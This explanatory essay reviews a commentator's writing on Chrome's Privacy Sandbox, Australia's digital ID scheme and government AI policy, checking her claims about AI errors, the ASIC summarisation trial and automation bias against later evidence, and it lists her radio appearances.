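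The article is about Privacy Sandbox, a set of features that Google was adding to its Chrome browser to replace third-party cookies. These cookies are small files that let an advertising company recognise the same browser on different sites. If someone looks at toasters in an online shop and then visits a news site, a company with cookies on both sites can show them toaster ads there.

With the new features, Chrome would do this itself. It would use her browsing history to pick general topics, perhaps "kitchen appliances", and give them to advertisers on request. Another feature would let the shop show her toaster ads on other sites, and a third would report whether she clicked on them.

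Mealy objected that an advertising company would be doing the tracking, since ads made up 57.8% of Google's revenue. She wrote that Google could "essentially" listen to people everywhere on the web. That is too strong, because Chrome worked out the topics on the user's device, and a topic such as "kitchen appliances" reveals much less than a list of every page the user has read. But Google had not yet turned off third-party cookies, so users could have both kinds of tracking at once.

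She thought some tracking was useful, such as when a shop reminds you to replace your toothbrush every three months. She told readers who liked such ads to leave the settings on, and said others could switch them off or move to Safari, Firefox or a specialist browser such as Brave.

In 2024 Google dropped its promise to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, and in October 2025 it announced that it would retire most of Privacy Sandbox, including the advertising topics. Chrome therefore kept third-party cookies, the form of tracking that Mealy had compared to a bug in a spy film.

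### The national digital ID

Two weeks after the Chrome article, Mealy wrote about a government plan to let Australians prove who they are with a phone app. In *A national digital ID scheme is being proposed*, she explains that someone applying for a bank loan could approve an identity check in the app instead of sending the bank a copy of their passport. The scheme was to be voluntary.

Mealy saw a need for this. Identity crime had cost Australia an estimated A$3.1 billion in 2018–19, and hackers had recently stolen customer records from the insurer Medibank, the phone company Optus and the lender Latitude. She welcomed the draft law's limits on how organisations could request, store and disclose personal details, and its extra powers for the information commissioner.

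She had three main objections:

- **Security:** Researchers had found a flaw in the government's existing app, MyGovID, in 2020, and the tax office had declined to fix it. A lost or hacked phone could also expose someone's data.
- **A bigger target:** Linking identity systems would create a "honeypot", a store of data so valuable that it attracts hackers.
- **Surveillance:** The government could end up with a view of people's dealings with both public bodies and private companies, and small changes to the law could let it track them.

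The honeypot objection has to be weighed against the risks of not having the scheme. If 30 companies each keep a copy of a customer's passport, a thief has 30 places to try. A central system would leave fewer places to attack, but a successful break-in could affect far more people. Which is safer depends on how much the system stores and how well the government protects it. Mealy doubted that the government would protect it well, because government authorities had reported 14 of the 44 breaches in one list for the first half of 2023. That is a poor record, but it doesn't show whether they were worse than companies, because the list doesn't include how much data each group held.

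Parliament passed the Digital ID Act in May 2024, and the scheme began late that year. It remained voluntary, and MyGovID became myID. The act limits how digital IDs can be used to profile people's online behaviour, which partly meets her third objection, though a later parliament could loosen that limit. In 2025 Mealy told UniSC that the digital ID discussions had been "really impactful", but she did not say what they had changed.

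### Should more Australians use AI?

On 5 September 2024 the Australian government released a voluntary AI safety standard and proposed stronger regulation for high-risk uses. Ed Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science, said that more people needed to use AI and that this required building trust.

His argument makes sense if fear is keeping people away from something useful. A bank might be able to approve loans faster with AI, but its customers may refuse to use it because they expect unfair treatment. More customers might accept the system if the bank has to test it and let them challenge its decisions. The opposition also worried about missing out on AI's opportunities. In their *Dissenting report* for the Senate's AI inquiry, McGrath and Reynolds wanted safeguards that would not get in the way of those opportunities.

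Mealy's reply, *The government says more people need to use AI*, came out in The Conversation the same day, and the Indian magazine Down To Earth republished it on 6 September. She supported regulation and thought an international standard on managing AI would lead to better use of it, but she opposed the "blind hyping of AI use". She wanted people to learn which uses of AI are good and which aren't, and thought public distrust was entirely reasonable.

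Mealy ends the article by urging the government not to mandate that people use and trust AI. Husic had not proposed making anyone use it, and the new standard was voluntary. Both wanted safer AI, and they disagreed mainly about whether wider use was a good aim in itself. Mealy's advice might still lead to somewhat wider use, since it is hard to learn what AI is good for without trying it.

### Strawberries and glue

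Mealy's evidence included mistakes made by AI tools. She wrote that ChatGPT couldn't identify the letters in "strawberry" and seemed to be getting less accurate, and that Google's Gemini had recommended putting glue on pizza.

Chatbots at the time often said that "strawberry" had two r's. Software splits text into chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", before a language model processes it, so the model doesn't receive the separate letters. A week after the article, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, and showed it counting the three r's correctly. Today's leading models can do this easily.

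The claim about falling accuracy probably comes from a Stanford study that Mealy had cited in August 2023. In the study, GPT-4's score on identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March of that year to 2.4% in June. The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model could go from a very high score to a very low one just by switching its usual answer from yes to no. The study showed that a product could change a lot without warning, which was Mealy's point in 2023, but not that ChatGPT was getting worse in general. Later models have been far more capable.

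The pizza advice came from the AI summaries in Google's search results, which had apparently drawn on an old joke on the discussion site Reddit. It is a fair example of a system repeating nonsense from the web, but people spotted it at once, which counts against Mealy's claim that we have no way of verifying what AI produces. A reader can compare a summary with the original, and a programmer can run a piece of code. But checking takes time, and if it takes as long to check a summary as to write one, the AI hasn't saved any work.

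### The government's own trial

Mealy also wrote that recent government reporting had shown humans to be "more effective, efficient and productive than AI". She was almost certainly referring to a trial for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies. The news site Crikey had reported the results two days earlier, in an article that Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* quotes.

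Amazon ran the trial for ASIC, comparing several models and choosing Llama2-70B, which Meta had released in 2023, to summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. The summaries had to include mentions of ASIC, recommendations and calls for more regulation, with page references. ASIC staff did the same task from the same instructions, according to Riotact (2024), a Canberra news site.

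Reviewers then marked the summaries without knowing that AI had written some of them. Futurism reported that the AI summaries scored 47% and the human ones 81%. The reviewers found wrong information, missing nuance and misplaced emphasis in the AI summaries. ASIC shelved the tool straight after the pilot, according to FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster*.

This is good evidence that Llama 2 was bad at this job, but much weaker evidence about AI in general, because the trial covered only five documents and one model, and stronger models already existed. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* reported that the agency thought later models would probably do better. The scores measure the quality of the summaries, not how long they took, so they support "effective" better than "efficient" or "productive".

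The Australian Treasury's later *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) was more favourable to AI. It found the clearest benefits in basic office tasks, including summarising, which Llama 2 had done badly. But the Treasury didn't directly measure how much time staff saved on these tasks, and none of its findings are as rigorous as ASIC's blind marking. Staff also thought Copilot was unsuitable for more complex work. Together, these results fit Mealy's advice to choose the right tasks better than her claim that people outperform AI.

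### Problems that better AI may not solve

Several of Mealy's other concerns, including bias, don't depend on AI performing badly. If a company has favoured men for years, a recruitment system that learns from the company's past decisions can become very good at predicting whom it would hire, and so continue to favour men. Human recruiters can be biased too, though, so the system could still be an improvement if the company tests and corrects it.

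Mealy also raised concerns about privacy. She noted that ChatGPT, Gemini and the transcription service Otter.ai processed much of their data outside Australia, and that users often couldn't tell who had access to it or whether the companies trained new models on it. If a physiotherapist uses such a service to write up her appointments, her patients' medical details may go overseas. Accurate notes don't reduce that risk, and they make the service more tempting to use. Processing the data in Australia would address where it goes, but wouldn't limit how the company uses it.

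Her argument about surveillance is weaker. She feared that encouraging AI use without enough education could lead to "a comprehensive system of automated surveillance and control", but she doesn't explain how. If a man asks ChatGPT to improve his job application, the information goes to OpenAI. The Australian government would need to get hold of that data, have the power to use it and match it to other records before it could use it to monitor him. Better AI does make one part of this easier, since software can now read millions of messages that would once have required a large staff.

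Her strongest point is about automation bias, which she describes as users' tendency to believe that technology is smarter than they are. If an official uses AI to assess 1,000 benefit claims and it gets 200 wrong, the official will soon notice and start checking them all. If it gets only two wrong, the official may stop checking, and two people lose money they are owed. The more accurate system does far less harm overall, but its mistakes are harder to catch, so people need a way to challenge a decision.

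### What the government did next

In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the Australian government set aside the proposed mandatory rules for high-risk AI, the part of the 2024 announcement that Mealy liked. It relied mainly on existing laws instead and continued to encourage wider use of AI.

The government also dropped a planned AI advisory body after 15 months of preparation, according to the February 2026 notes for *Download This Show*, ABC Australia's weekly radio program and podcast about technology. The government set up an Australian AI Safety Institute instead. Such an institute can test AI systems and advise ministers, but without new laws it can't make companies follow its advice. Mealy had wanted AI to be regulated but not promoted, and Australia has so far seen more promotion than regulation.

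### On the radio

Mealy was a guest on the episode about the advisory body. She also appears regularly on ABC radio's National Weekend Evenings. The notes from ABC Australia and the episode list at Play Podcasts' *Download This Show* show that she was on *Download This Show* at least four times in a year:

- **18 July 2025:** how to tell AI-generated writing and music from human work
- **7 November 2025:** self-driving taxis in Australia, Elon Musk's alternative to Wikipedia, and Facebook Dating
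- **27 February 2026:** whether the social media site X shifts people's politics, the advisory body, and a way to trace 3D-printed guns
- **12 June 2026:** a leaked Microsoft plan to make people "addicted" to its AI assistant, a new version of Apple's Siri, and the public release of Mythos, an AI model that its developer Anthropic had earlier held back as too powerful

She shared each episode with another guest, and the notes don't record who said what. Declan Humphreys, her co-author on the AI hype paper, talked about AI and religion on the show a week after her November appearance.

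Some of her broadcasting is lighter. When asked for her favourite topics, she mentioned using AI to translate whale song, and "sleep-influencers", who let people online watch them sleep and wake them in startling ways. She also loves the history of technology, and singled out a discussion of old software that mentioned a headstone in South Korea for Internet Explorer.
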